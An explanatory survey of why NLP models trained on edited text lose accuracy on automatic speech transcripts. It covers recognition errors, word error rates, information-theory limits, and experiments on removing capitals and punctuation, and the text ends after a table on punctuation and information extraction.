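# How NLP models trained on clean text perform on automatic speech transcripts

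## How a speech transcript differs from edited text

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with written human language. NLP programs mark the names in a document, sort messages by topic, translate, summarise and answer questions. Most of them were trained on text that people wrote and usually corrected before publishing, such as news stories, encyclopaedia articles and web pages. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into written words. Organisations with a lot of recorded speech, such as call centres and hospitals, commonly join the two in a cascade, where a recogniser produces a transcript and a separate text model processes it.

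Text models often do worse on speech transcripts than on ordinary writing. In *Why Aren't We NER Yet?*, Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues (2023) coined the term "ASR-NLP gap" for this drop in accuracy and gave three reasons for it. Conversation lacks the grammatical structure of written prose, and the recognisers left out punctuation and sentence breaks and got some words wrong. Their experiments tested named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding names, dates, amounts and similar phrases and labelling each by type. The models missed entities even where the recogniser had every word right.

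### From sound to text model

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, give the example of a speaker who says "The train from Boston is leaving on time". A microphone turns the sound into a long series of numbers, and the recogniser has to find the words that most probably produced them. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* that older recognisers split this job between three models. An acoustic model matched the audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model matched the sounds to written characters, and a language model combined the characters into likely words and phrases. Modern systems use a single model trained on huge collections of recordings paired with transcripts. Both older and modern recognisers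 balance how well words match the audio against how likely people are to say them.

A speech recogniser can confuse words that sound alike, such as "Boston" and "Austin" or "leaving" and "leading". On a poor line it might write "The train to Austin is leading again", and on a worse one "Rain in Austin indeed". The text model receives only the transcript. If a user asks which city the sentence mentions, the model will answer Austin, which matches the transcript but not what the speaker said. If the user asks whether the train is on time, the model can't tell, because the words it needs are missing from the transcript.

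### What changes on the page

An example from Szymański and colleagues shows nearly all the differences between edited text and a speech transcript. The edited sentence is "I am to see Dr Smith at 9 am on Monday, May 14th", and spaCy, a widely used open-source NLP library, correctly found a person, a time and a date in it. The researchers then wrote out what a speech recogniser would more likely produce. "Dr Smith" became "doctor Smith", "9 am" became "nine I am", "May 14th" became "may for teen", and "uhm yeah monday" appeared where the speaker hesitated. In this version, spaCy found only part of the name and the date, missed the time, and labelled "uhm" an organisation. It found no entities at all after they put everything in lower case and added a few more wrong words.

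English uses capital letters to mark names, so "May" in mid-sentence is probably a month, while "may" is probably a verb. A transcript in a single case loses that clue, and one with capitals in the wrong places gives false clues. Even in clean text, capitals are only a rough guide to names. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) wrote 106 English messages to test dictation software. Of the 327 words with a capital in mid-sentence, only 156 were names.

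Speech has pauses and changes in pitch but no punctuation marks, so a recogniser has to infer punctuation or leave it out. Without punctuation, "no more calls today" could be a refusal or a request for more calls ("No. More calls today."). Wrong punctuation can also cause errors. Harrington and colleagues found a question mark after the word "they" in the middle of an utterance, which a text model could easily treat as the end of a sentence. Conversation does not always divide into sentences anyway. In *Enriching Speech Recognition with Automatic Detection of Sentence Boundaries and Disfluencies*, Liu, Shriberg and colleagues used "sentence-like units", which can be as short as a lone "uhhuh". These units averaged about seven words in their telephone conversations and about twelve or thirteen in broadcast news.

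Disfluency covers the fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections of unrehearsed speech. Liu and colleagues give the example "Show me flights from Boston on uh from Denver on Monday". A booking program would find two departure cities here, although the speaker has withdrawn the first. Disfluency can take up a large share of the words. Another of their examples, a stretch of real conversation that begins "but uh i i i i think that you know i mean", shrinks from 66 words to 33 when they tidy it. Conversational grammar also differs from written grammar. People say "they was", or reply with a phrase where a writer would use a sentence. An exact human transcript would contain all of these features, because they come from the speech and not from recognition errors.

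Recognition errors are mistakes the recogniser makes. Researchers find them by comparing its output with a reference transcript, a careful human transcript that they treat as free of word errors. Harrington and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of error with the utterance "I was at home". Transcribing it as "He was at home" is a substitution, "I was home" a deletion, and "I was not at home" an insertion.

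The researchers also counted errors in about an hour of conversation from thirteen young British men with regional accents, transcribed by CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser. Errors accounted for around 10% of the transcripts. Of these, 59% were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions. Some produced nonsense, as when "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, became "good monkey". Others gave no sign of an error, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The researchers judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning, and about a quarter did so while still making sense and sounding like what the speaker had said. The real count may be a little higher, because they made the reference transcript by correcting CrisperWhisper's output and noticed that they had missed errors in the early rounds.

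Numbers also differ, since a writer puts "2020" or "$5" where a speaker says "twenty twenty" or "five dollars". Converting the spoken form to the written one is called inverse text normalisation, and recognisers differ in how they handle it. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote 68% of the scripts' digits as words, while two models from the company AssemblyAI wrote 41–42% of the number words as digits. The number is still correct in such cases, but a text model that learned dates from newspapers may not treat "twenty twenty" as a year.

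### What text models learn from

Studies of the gap often use the same few standard datasets. CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories in which annotators marked four types of entity: persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class. OntoNotes has eighteen entity types and a broader mix of material, including news, web text and some broadcast and telephone conversation. The first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of the passage. Large language models (LLMs), which are general-purpose text models, are trained on far more writing than these datasets contain, including chat and subtitles. Their training data therefore includes some text that is closer to speech, but developers seldom publish what proportion.

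The usual source of speech for comparison is Switchboard, a collection of some 2,400 American telephone conversations from the early 1990s in which strangers talked about a set topic. Liu and colleagues compared telephone speech from Switchboard and a similar collection with broadcast news. Words that the speaker went on to repeat, revise or abandon made up 8.5% of the telephone speech and 1.7% of the news. Fillers, including phrases such as "you know", made up 9.2% and 2.1%. The news speakers were mostly professionals reading from a teleprompter, so broadcast speech can be closer to edited text than to a phone call.

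Present-day calls look similar. *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026) examined customer-service calls at eleven companies and found a filler or a phrase like "you know" in 24.2% of the customers' utterances, and an immediately repeated word in 11.4%. These counts come from automatic transcripts, so they leave out any hesitations the speech recogniser dropped.

Researchers usually score NER, and often question answering as well, with the F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, recall is the share of the right answers that it found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

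F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The example about the appointment with Dr Smith contains three entities. In the transcript-like version, spaCy marked four phrases: "Smith", "monday", "uhm" and "monday" again. If the scoring accepts shortened phrases and counts the date only once, two of the four phrases are correct (precision 0.50) and two of the three entities are found (recall 0.67), which gives an F1 of 0.57. The official CoNLL-2003 scoring counts a phrase only if it matches the whole entity, so all four are wrong and F1 is zero. A reported fall in F1 therefore depends partly on the scoring rules.

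### Counting recognition errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

A program first lines up the two texts so as to need the fewest corrections. For the train announcement the result looks like this.

| Reference | The | train | from | Boston | is | leaving | on | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
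| Recogniser | The | train | to | Austin | is | leading | again | – |
| Error | | | substitution | substitution | | substitution | substitution | deletion |

Four substitutions and one deletion against an eight-word reference make five errors, a word error rate (WER) of 62.5%. "Rain in Austin indeed" shares no words with the reference and scores 100%. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but do not lengthen the reference.

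WER counts every error equally. If the speaker said "I was at home", the transcripts "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" all score 25%, although only the last reverses the meaning. WER also doesn't measure how close a wrong word is to the right one. Harrington and colleagues mention "gum" transcribed as "gun", which is one wrong word out of one but only one wrong letter out of three. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, and researchers prefer it for languages such as Korean, where word boundaries are unclear. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's recogniser had a WER of 34.6% on Hindi but a CER of 16.3%, because many of its wrong words were off by only a few characters.

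Most published WERs also ignore many of the differences between a transcript and edited text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a public ranking of 86 recognisers is scored. Before scoring, a program removes capitals, punctuation and fillers from both the recogniser's output and the reference transcript, and puts numbers into a common form. This is fair to recognisers that follow different conventions, but it means that a low WER guarantees only that the words are mostly right.

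### What current recognisers write

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, and many of its successors write capitals, punctuation and often digits, so it is no longer safe to assume that a transcript lacks punctuation. In the 2000s, Liu and colleagues wrote that recognisers produced "simply a stream of words", and Szymański and colleagues still described ASR output as unpunctuated in 2023.

Speech recognisers make mistakes with capitals and punctuation. In October and November 2026, Mansoor and colleagues played recordings of one person reading in a quiet room to eleven current recognisers. Error rates ranged from 3.9% to 13.6% when the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, and from 8.8% to 22.8% when it counted them. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Earnings25*, found a similar rise on 498 hours of company earnings calls. The error rate rose from 8.4% to 14.0% for Whisper large-v2,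 and from 6.4% to 10.8% for Parakeet, a recogniser from NVIDIA. Some of the difference must be a matter of taste, since two good human transcribers will not place every comma alike.

Many current recognisers also tidy what the speaker said. *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested several on conversational English from speakers in India, Indonesia and Latin America. Depending on the region, Whisper kept 1.6–7.1% of the fillers and Parakeet 0.4–4.2%, while Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Omni kept 82.5–93.0%. Another AI model wrote most of the reference transcripts, so these figures depend on how accurately it transcribed fillers. Some services let the customer choose. Google's Gemini recogniser, for example, writes every word by default but has a mode that removes fillers, repeats and self-corrections. Recognisers can also correct grammar. Harrington and colleagues saw "for long time"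 become "for a long time", and two abandoned phrases, "I don't know" and "pop culture is", become the single statement "I don't know what pop culture is". Such transcripts resemble edited text more closely than older ones did, but they are sometimes further from what the speaker said.

Recognisers now get far more words right than they used to. Harrington and colleagues put the WER of the best systems in 2005 at around 20–30%, and that of the top system on the Open ASR Leaderboard in late 2026 at about 4.4%. The leaderboard figure is an average, and error rates vary widely between kinds of speech. Cohere (2026), whose own model then held first place, published the leaderboard scores of nine systems by test set. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded role-played service calls in fourteen English accents and ran twelve open models on them. Chattopadhyay,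 Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026), in *Beyond Fresh Starts*, tested two of the fast recognisers that voice assistants need, which transcribe while the caller is still talking. *Responsible ASR* (2026), which covers real customer-support calls with the narrow sound range of a telephone line, reports by far the highest error rates.

| Kind of speech | Recognisers | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings (LibriSpeech) | Nine leaderboard systems | 1.3–2.1% | Cohere |
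| Meetings (AMI) | The same nine | 8.2–17.1% | Cohere |
| Company earnings calls (Earnings-22) | The same nine | 8.5–11.8% | Cohere |
| Role-played call-centre calls | Twelve open models | 8.3–16.0% | Beck and colleagues |
| Telephone talk between strangers (Switchboard) | Two fast recognisers | 10.2–12.4% | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| Private telephone calls (CallHome) | The same two | 13.5–15.4% | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
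| Real customer-support calls | Whisper large-v3, Google Telephony | 27.2–28.7% | *Responsible ASR* |

The rows come from different systems and scoring rules, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between read speech and everything else is too large for those factors to explain. Error rates also vary by accent within a row. Beck and colleagues measured an average of 6.2% for Australian speakers and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers across the twelve models. Training data matters too. Both fast recognisers were trained on other Switchboard recordings, which probably lowered their Switchboard error rates, and *Responsible ASR* reduced the error rate on its support calls to 12.3% with a small in-house model tuned to such calls. The high error rate of untuned systems on real calls is one of several findings from systems in daily use that cast doubt on whether benchmark error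 rates carry over to a given workplace.

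## What theory predicts about unfamiliar form and lost information

A text model can fail on a transcript for two reasons. The first is unfamiliar form, where the transcript contains what the task needs but in a form absent from the model's training data, such as a year written as "twenty twenty". The second is lost information, where the transcript no longer contains what the task needs, as when "Austin" has replaced "Boston" and nothing else in the text points to Boston. Training on transcripts can fix problems with unfamiliar form, but lost information has to come from the audio or from other context, such as the caller's booking.

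Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, made a similar distinction for systems that translate speech. The translation models they described were trained on written language but received spoken language, which is a case of unfamiliar form. The usual remedies are to retrain the model, remove disfluencies or insert punctuation. They also identified two problems that lose information. The recogniser passes on a single transcript, which may be wrong, and the transcript leaves out intonation, so information can be missing even when every word is right. For example, "will you have cheese or jam" can offer two examples or the only two choices, depending on how the speaker says it, and Japanese needs a different sentence for each.

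### What processing cannot restore

Information theory makes the idea of lost information exact. Call the audio A, the transcript T and the correct answer to the task Y. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and a yes/no question with equally likely answers has one bit. The mutual information I(T;Y) is the amount by which reading the transcript reduces that uncertainty, H(Y) − H(Y|T). The data-processing inequality states that

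I(T;Y) ≤ I(A;Y)

A transcript cannot carry more information about the answer than the audio did, provided that each step works only from the output of the step before (Venkataramanan, 2015, *Data Processing, Fano's Inequality, Channel Coding Converse*). Likewise, the text model's output cannot carry more information about the answer than the transcript does. If the recogniser also has the customer's contact list, the limit is the information about the answer in the audio and the list combined.

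The lecture notes *Properties of Information Measures 2* prove the inequality by expanding the joint information in two ways. Here that gives I(A;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(A;Y|T), because the transcript adds nothing for someone who already has the audio. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls the difference the "acoustic surplus":

acoustic surplus = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(A;Y|T)

The surplus is the information about the answer that the audio would still add for someone who had read the transcript. Billa calls a task text-sufficient when the surplus is close to zero, as it should be for topic classification or factual questions, and text-insufficient when the answer depends on tone of voice, as with sarcasm. The label also depends on the recogniser, since a bad enough transcript makes any task text-insufficient. Billa then tested whether models that take audio directly use the surplus.

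A better text model cannot recover information that the transcript has lost. *EvA* (2026) argues that further training can help audio models make better use of the evidence that reaches them, but cannot bring back what an earlier stage discarded. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) gives an example with decisions that should depend partly on how a person sounds. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each read the same transcripts. Giving the models these transcripts instead of the written words shifted their decisions by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the study's scale, too little to distinguish from zero. Adding tags for emotion and sound events to the transcripts raised the shift to 0.06, which was barely clear of zero.

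### One cue or several

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and the answer hangs on whether the speaker said "did" or "didn't". The recogniser swaps the two words 10% of the time, in both directions, and nothing else in the transcript bears on the answer. The best rule is to trust the word, which is right 90% of the time. No text model can exceed that, whatever its size. Of the original one bit, the transcript keeps

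1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

If the recording is clear, the acoustic surplus is the other 0.47.

The loss comes from not knowing which words are wrong. If the recogniser swapped the words every time, the transcript would keep the full bit of information. A model trained on clean text would get every answer wrong, but a model trained on transcripts would learn to reverse the swap and get every answer right. A recognition error therefore doesn't always destroy information. Real errors are seldom so regular, though. In the British recordings that Harrington and colleagues studied, "Leicester" was transcribed as "less time", "less to" and "let's".

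Now suppose the speech contains three separate cues to the answer, and the recogniser flips each one independently 10% of the time. A majority vote is right if at least two survive:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Accuracy rises from 90% to 97.2% with three cues, and would reach 99.1% with five. This is why tasks with a lot of redundancy tolerate errors. As Billa points out, a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic of a news story, while one dropped negation can reverse the sentiment of a review. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In one of the British recordings, the recogniser left out eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, and any three cues in that stretch would have been lost together.

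For tasks with many possible answers, Fano's inequality converts lost information into a minimum error rate. In the form Venkataramanan gives,

error rate ≥ (H(Y|T) − 1) ÷ log₂(number of possible answers)

If callers each ask for one of 1,024 equally popular products, identifying the product takes 10 bits of information. If a recogniser loses the product name completely in 40% of calls and gets it right in the rest, the transcripts leave an average of 4 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality then implies that any model identifying the product from the transcript will be wrong in at least 30% of calls. Even the best possible model would be wrong in almost 40%, because it can only guess when the name is lost, so the inequality gives a valid minimum that is well below the actual error rate.

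### Information a model cannot use

Restoring capitals and punctuation to a transcript can help a language model, even though the data-processing inequality implies that a program that sees only the transcript cannot add information to it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader could in principle work out the key to an encrypted message, so the message is as informative as the original. A real language model can get almost nothing from the encrypted message, so decrypting it helps a great deal.

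Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of models, V. They take the model in V that predicts the answer best from the transcript, and write H_V(Y|T) for the uncertainty it still has on average:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Processing text can increase the amount of information a model can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a transformation creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. Truecasing, which restores capital letters, can help a model in this way.

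These definitions divide a clean-trained model's expected loss on transcripts into three parts. The first, H(Y|T), is the uncertainty that any reader would have because the transcript has lost information. The second, H_V(Y|T) − H(Y|T), comes from information that models of this family cannot extract even after training on transcripts. The third is any loss above H_V(Y|T). It comes from training on a different kind of text, and is the only part that retraining can remove.

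### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier trained on one kind of data can do on another. For a task with two possible labels and a classifier h from a class H, their result, applied to transcripts, is

ε_transcript(h) ≤ ε_clean(h) + ½ d_HΔH(clean, transcript) + λ

The error rate on transcripts is at most the error rate on clean text, plus half the distance between the two kinds of text, plus the best single classifier's combined error on both. A further term accounts for error in estimating the distance from a limited sample.

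Two classifiers from the class may disagree at different rates on clean text and on transcripts. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Estimating it requires no labelled text. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart, since the distance is larger when they are easier to distinguish. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_clean + ε_transcript that any one classifier in the class can achieve, and measuring it requires labelled transcripts.

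Unfamiliar form mainly increases the distance, while lost information mainly increases λ. Suppose the transcripts are entirely in lower case and the task never depends on capitals. A classifier that ignores capitals can be right on both kinds of text, so λ is zero. But if the class includes two classifiers that disagree only on text without capitals, the distance is 2, and the bound does not rule out even a 100% error rate for a model trained on clean text. In the "did"/"didn't" example, the swaps are equally common in both directions, so the transcripts as a group look exactly like clean text and the distance is zero. However, every classifier is wrong on at least 10% of the transcripts, so λ is 0.10.

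Comparing unlabelled transcripts with clean text can therefore reveal unfamiliar form but will miss wrong words that look plausible. The two terms do not separate these problems perfectly, because nonsense such as "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi" increases both the distance and λ.

The bound is also too loose to forecast error rates. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews by training classifiers on reviews of other products and testing them on reviews of clothing. As predicted, error was higher when the training reviews were more distant from the clothing reviews. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well over one half, a higher error rate than guessing would give. They left out λ because they expected much the same positive and negative words to work for every product. For transcripts that contain wrong words, λ may be too large to ignore.

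### How often a name survives

A simple model uses the error rate to give a rough estimate of the share of named entities lost in transcription. If the recogniser gets each word wrong with probability w, independently of the others, it transcribes a name of n words correctly with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. The share of names lost is then 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ, which is about nw when w is small.

| Error rate per word | One-word names lost | Two-word | Three-word | Five-word |
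|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 67.2% |

For names of one or two words, each extra point of WER should therefore reduce the share of names recovered by one or two points. Measured losses are roughly that size, ranging from about 0.7 points of F1 per point of WER in *Named Entity Extraction from Noisy Input* (Miller, Boisen and colleagues, 2000) to a relative loss of about twice the WER in *The effects of speech recognition and punctuation on information extraction performance* (Makhoul, Baron and colleagues, 2005).

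The agreement is partly luck, because some of the model's wrong assumptions raise its estimate and others lower it. Errors cluster, so they affect fewer names than they would if they were independent. Hetherington (1995), in *New words*, counted about 1.5 word errors for every word outside the recogniser's vocabulary, some of them in neighbouring words. Mansoor and colleagues note that a WER of 9% on eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing. If the two words of a name always failed together, a 10% error rate would cause the loss of 10% of two-word names instead of 19%.

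However, recognisers get names wrong more often than other words. Miller and colleagues found that words in names could be up to ten times as likely as others to be missing from a recogniser's vocabulary. Current recognisers can spell out words they were not trained on, but names are still difficult. Errors made up only around 10% of the transcripts in the British study, yet "Leicester" was transcribed correctly 8 times out of 13 and "Bradford" 12 out of 16. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tested 19 recognisers on items such as email addresses, file paths and commands. The recogniser with the lowest WER came twelfth for getting these items exactly right, and the two rankings were only weakly related across all 19. Predicting performance on names therefore requires the error rate on names, which the overall WER does not provide.

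The predicted loss also depends on how names are scored. The model counts a name as lost if any word is wrong, which matches the entity error rate in *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026). The named entity error rate in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) is instead the share of words in names that are wrong or missing. A three-word name with one wrong word scores 100% on the first measure and 33% on the second, where the expected loss is w for names of any length. Some scoring methods check only an entity's position and type, so transcribing "Boston" as "Austin" is not counted as an error, because both are places.

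### Matched and unmatched training

Experiments can separate the two causes by changing the training text. In an unmatched test, researchers train a model on clean text and test it on degraded text, so the fall in accuracy measures both causes together. In matched training, they degrade the training text in the same way as the test text, for example by removing capitals from both. The model can then learn the form, so any remaining fall measures lost information. If a model scored 90 on clean text, 70 on transcripts without retraining and 84 after retraining on transcripts, about 6 points of the 20-point fall would come from lost information and 14 from unfamiliar form.

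Sperber and Paulik recommended the same comparison for speech translation, citing a 2013 experiment in which matched training data greatly improved a cascade. The theory of usable information also supports this comparison. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and only a matched test meets that assumption.

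In many studies, the training data matches the test data in one respect but not in another. Miller and colleagues retrained their name finder each time they removed capitals or punctuation, so those results measure the effect of lost information. They never trained it on recognition errors, so their figure of 0.7 points per point of WER combines the effects of lost information and unfamiliar form.

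Results from matched training can overstate how much information is lost if there are too few transcripts to learn from, or if a stronger model could have extracted more from the same text. Tests of LLMs on transcripts are usually neither fully matched nor fully unmatched, because LLM training data contain an unknown amount of speech-like text.

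## Experiments that remove capitals and punctuation

In an ablation experiment, researchers strip only the capitals or punctuation from a correct text. Every word is still right, so any fall in a model's accuracy must come from the missing capitals or punctuation. The size of the fall depends mostly on whether the researchers also retrain the model on stripped text. In English entity recognition, removing capitals has lowered F1 by one to six points with retraining and by nine to ninety points without it.

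### A name finder retrained for each condition

Miller and colleagues used human transcripts of 114 episodes of broadcast news, 98 for training (640,000 words) and 16 for testing (130,000 words). They made three further copies, one without capitals, one without punctuation and one without either. Their program, IdentiFinder, was a hidden Markov model, which labels each word in turn according to the word itself, features such as its capitals, and the word before it. It looked for people, organisations, locations, dates, times, sums of money and percentages. The researchers trained a separate model on each copy and tested it on text of the same kind, with these F1 scores:

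| | Capitals kept | Capitals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation kept | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Punctuation removed | 91.0 | 89.0 |

Removing capitals lowered the score by 2.3 points and removing punctuation lowered it by 1.4, a total of 3.7, but removing both lowered it by only 3.4. Miller and colleagues suggest that the model needed both cues to identify some names. It loses these names when either cue is removed, so they count towards both separate losses but only once towards the joint loss. Names that the model can identify from either cue alone have the opposite effect, because it loses them only when both cues are removed. The joint loss is therefore smaller than the sum if names that require both cues outnumber those the model can identify from either one. The 0.3-point difference is small, and because the four scores are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

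With this matched training, the 3.4 points estimate the information lost with the capitals and punctuation, at least for this type of model. The full loss between a newspaper and a perfect single-case transcript is probably larger, because the experiment did not measure the effect of spelling out numbers and expanding abbreviations such as "Dr." and "Sept.", which had already been done in all four copies.

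### Models that meet lowercase text for the first time

In *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019) first tested models trained on capitalised text on lower-case text. Their model for named-entity recognition combined a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions, with ELMo word representations learned from ordinary capitalised text. After training on CoNLL-2003 news stories, it scored 92.5 on the test stories and 34.5 on the same stories in lower case. The accuracy of a similar model for part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, fell from 97.9% to 88.7%.

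Retraining on lowercase text brought the entity score back up to 89.3 and the tagging accuracy to 97.5%. So about 55 points of the 58-point fall in entity recognition came from the mismatch between training and test text, and about 3 came from the information lost with the capitals. That loss is close to the 2.3 points that Miller and colleagues measured for capitals, although the two experiments used different models, texts and entity types.

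Two other teams ran the same comparison. Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, tested a linear model with hand-designed features, a BiLSTM, and a BiLSTM with ELMo. Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, rebuilt the original experiments from the published description, but used a BiLSTM without ELMo.

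| Model | Dataset | Normal text | Lowercase, not retrained | Lowercase, retrained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with ELMo | CoNLL-2003 | 92.5 | 34.5 | 89.3 | Mayhew and colleagues |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | CoNLL-2003 | 92.0 | 34.8 | 89.1 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| BiLSTM | CoNLL-2003 | 90.8 | 0.4 | 85.7 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| BiLSTM | CoNLL-2003 | 90.6 | 81.5 | 89.7 | Kuster and colleagues |
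| Linear | CoNLL-2003 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 83.7 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | OntoNotes | 88.7 | 66.6 | 85.3 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| BiLSTM | OntoNotes | 87.6 | 38.9 | 83.2 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| Linear | OntoNotes | 81.7 | 37.4 | 75.5 | Bodapati and colleagues |

Retraining recovers most of the loss in every row, but the scores without retraining are erratic. The two plain BiLSTMs on CoNLL-2003 follow the same published design, yet one scored 0.4 on lowercase text and the other 81.5. Kuster and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that models trained on capitalised text are unstable on text without capitals. This is plausible because nothing in such training determines how a model treats lowercase names, so small differences in the code could have a large effect. One model's drop in score without retraining is therefore a poor guide to another's.

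Two tweets from the tests by Bodapati and colleagues illustrate the two causes. In "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT", the normally trained BiLSTM missed the state, although "Ohio" occurs fifteen times in its training data. Versions trained or adapted to handle unusual capitalisation found it, so the error came from the unfamiliar capitals. In "Someone come with me to Raging Waters on Monday", the normally trained model used the capitals to recognise "Raging Waters" as a place. The model that worked only in lower case missed it, because without capitals the phrase could be an ordinary description of water.

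On text in all capitals, which some older recognisers produced, the ELMo model trained on CoNLL-2003 scored 71.6, about twice its lowercase score, while the one trained on OntoNotes scored 48.9, well below its lowercase score. The difference is probably because CoNLL-2003 has some titles, bylines and sports results in capitals, so its training data already included names in that form.

Results for German conflict. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) reports that lowercasing cut German F1 only from 82.7 to 73.6, while English and Czech fell by 32 to 43 points. The paper attributes the smaller drop to German's capitalisation of every noun, which makes a capital weaker evidence of a name. But the German BiLSTM of Bodapati and colleagues fell from 79.5 to 6.5 and recovered only to 69.8 with lowercase training. Their Dutch model also stayed about ten points below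 its original score after retraining, so capitals seem to have been as useful to these models in German as in Dutch.

### Truecasing, lowercase training and mixed training

A model trained only on lowercase text ignores capitals even where they would help. Mayhew and colleagues' lowercase model scored 89.3 on both normal and lowercase stories, three points below the original model's score on normal text. Mixed training avoids most of that loss by adding a lowercase copy of the training data to the original. This model scored 91.7 on normal text and 89.3 on lowercase text. Lowercasing a random half of the sentences instead, which adds no data, worked almost as well (91.7 and 89.1), so the larger training set does not explain the improvement.

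Truecasing the test stories without changing the model recovered less, giving an entity score of 82.9. The truecaser was trained on Wikipedia, and its F1 for restoring capitals fell from 93.0 there to 77.4 on the CoNLL-2003 test stories. The news stories follow conventions that Wikipedia does not, such as printing league tables in capitals. When the researchers truecased the training stories as well, so that both sets followed the same conventions, the entity score rose to 90.3.

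That is one point higher than with lowercase training, although in both cases the model started from text with no capitals. ELMo had learned from capitalised text, so restoring capitals probably put the stories into a form it could use better. Some of the 3 points that looked like lost information could therefore be recovered. In *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, Mayhew, Gupta and Roth (2019) improved results further by giving the entity model the truecaser's predictions as an extra input. This helped even when the word representations came from a version of BERT, an early language model, made for lowercase text.

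The other two teams also favoured mixed training. Bodapati and colleagues added lowercase and all-capital copies to the training data, and their ELMo model scored 91.3 on normal CoNLL-2003 text, 88.7 on lowercase text and 87.9 on all-capital text. Truecasing gave 86.2 on all three. In the reproduction, mixed training had the best average over normal and lowercase text.

The teams' results differ on tweets, which use capitals irregularly. Mayhew and colleagues found that mixed training raised F1 from 58.6 to 66.1, but they scored only whether the model found a name, not whether it identified the type. Bodapati and colleagues found a gain of three to four points. Kuster and colleagues saw no gain, with scores between 31 and 33 whether or not they mixed the data. Mixed training is well supported for text without capitals, but less so for text that uses them irregularly.

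### Commas and sentence breaks

Removing punctuation lowered IdentiFinder's score by only 1.4 points, but finding names depends mostly on nearby words. Makhoul and colleagues studied a system that also extracted relations between entities, such as who works for whom. They ran it on recogniser output, which also contained word errors. Replacing full punctuation with automatic sentence breaks reduced the entity score by 13.5% and the relation score by 25%. A relation joins two entities, so the system can miss it by getting either one wrong. The system needed sentence breaks, but their exact positions made little difference. Commas mattered much more than any other punctuation mark.

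*Punctuating Speech for Information Extraction* (Favre, Grishman and colleagues, 2008) makes a similar comparison on about four hours of broadcast news, half for tuning and half for testing. It uses both the words of the closed captions and the output of a recogniser with a WER of about 18%. Its "value" scores deduct weighted penalties for missing, invented and wrongly described items.

| Words | Punctuation | Entity value | Relation value |
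|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Full stops and commas | 55.7 | 22.1 |
| Captions | Full stops only | 56.3 | 20.0 |
| Captions | Breaks at pauses | 54.9 | 18.8 |
| Recogniser | Full stops and commas | 46.9 | 20.0 |
| Recogniser | Full stops only | 47.3 | 16.5 |
| Recogniser | Breaks at pauses | 47.0 | 15.6 |

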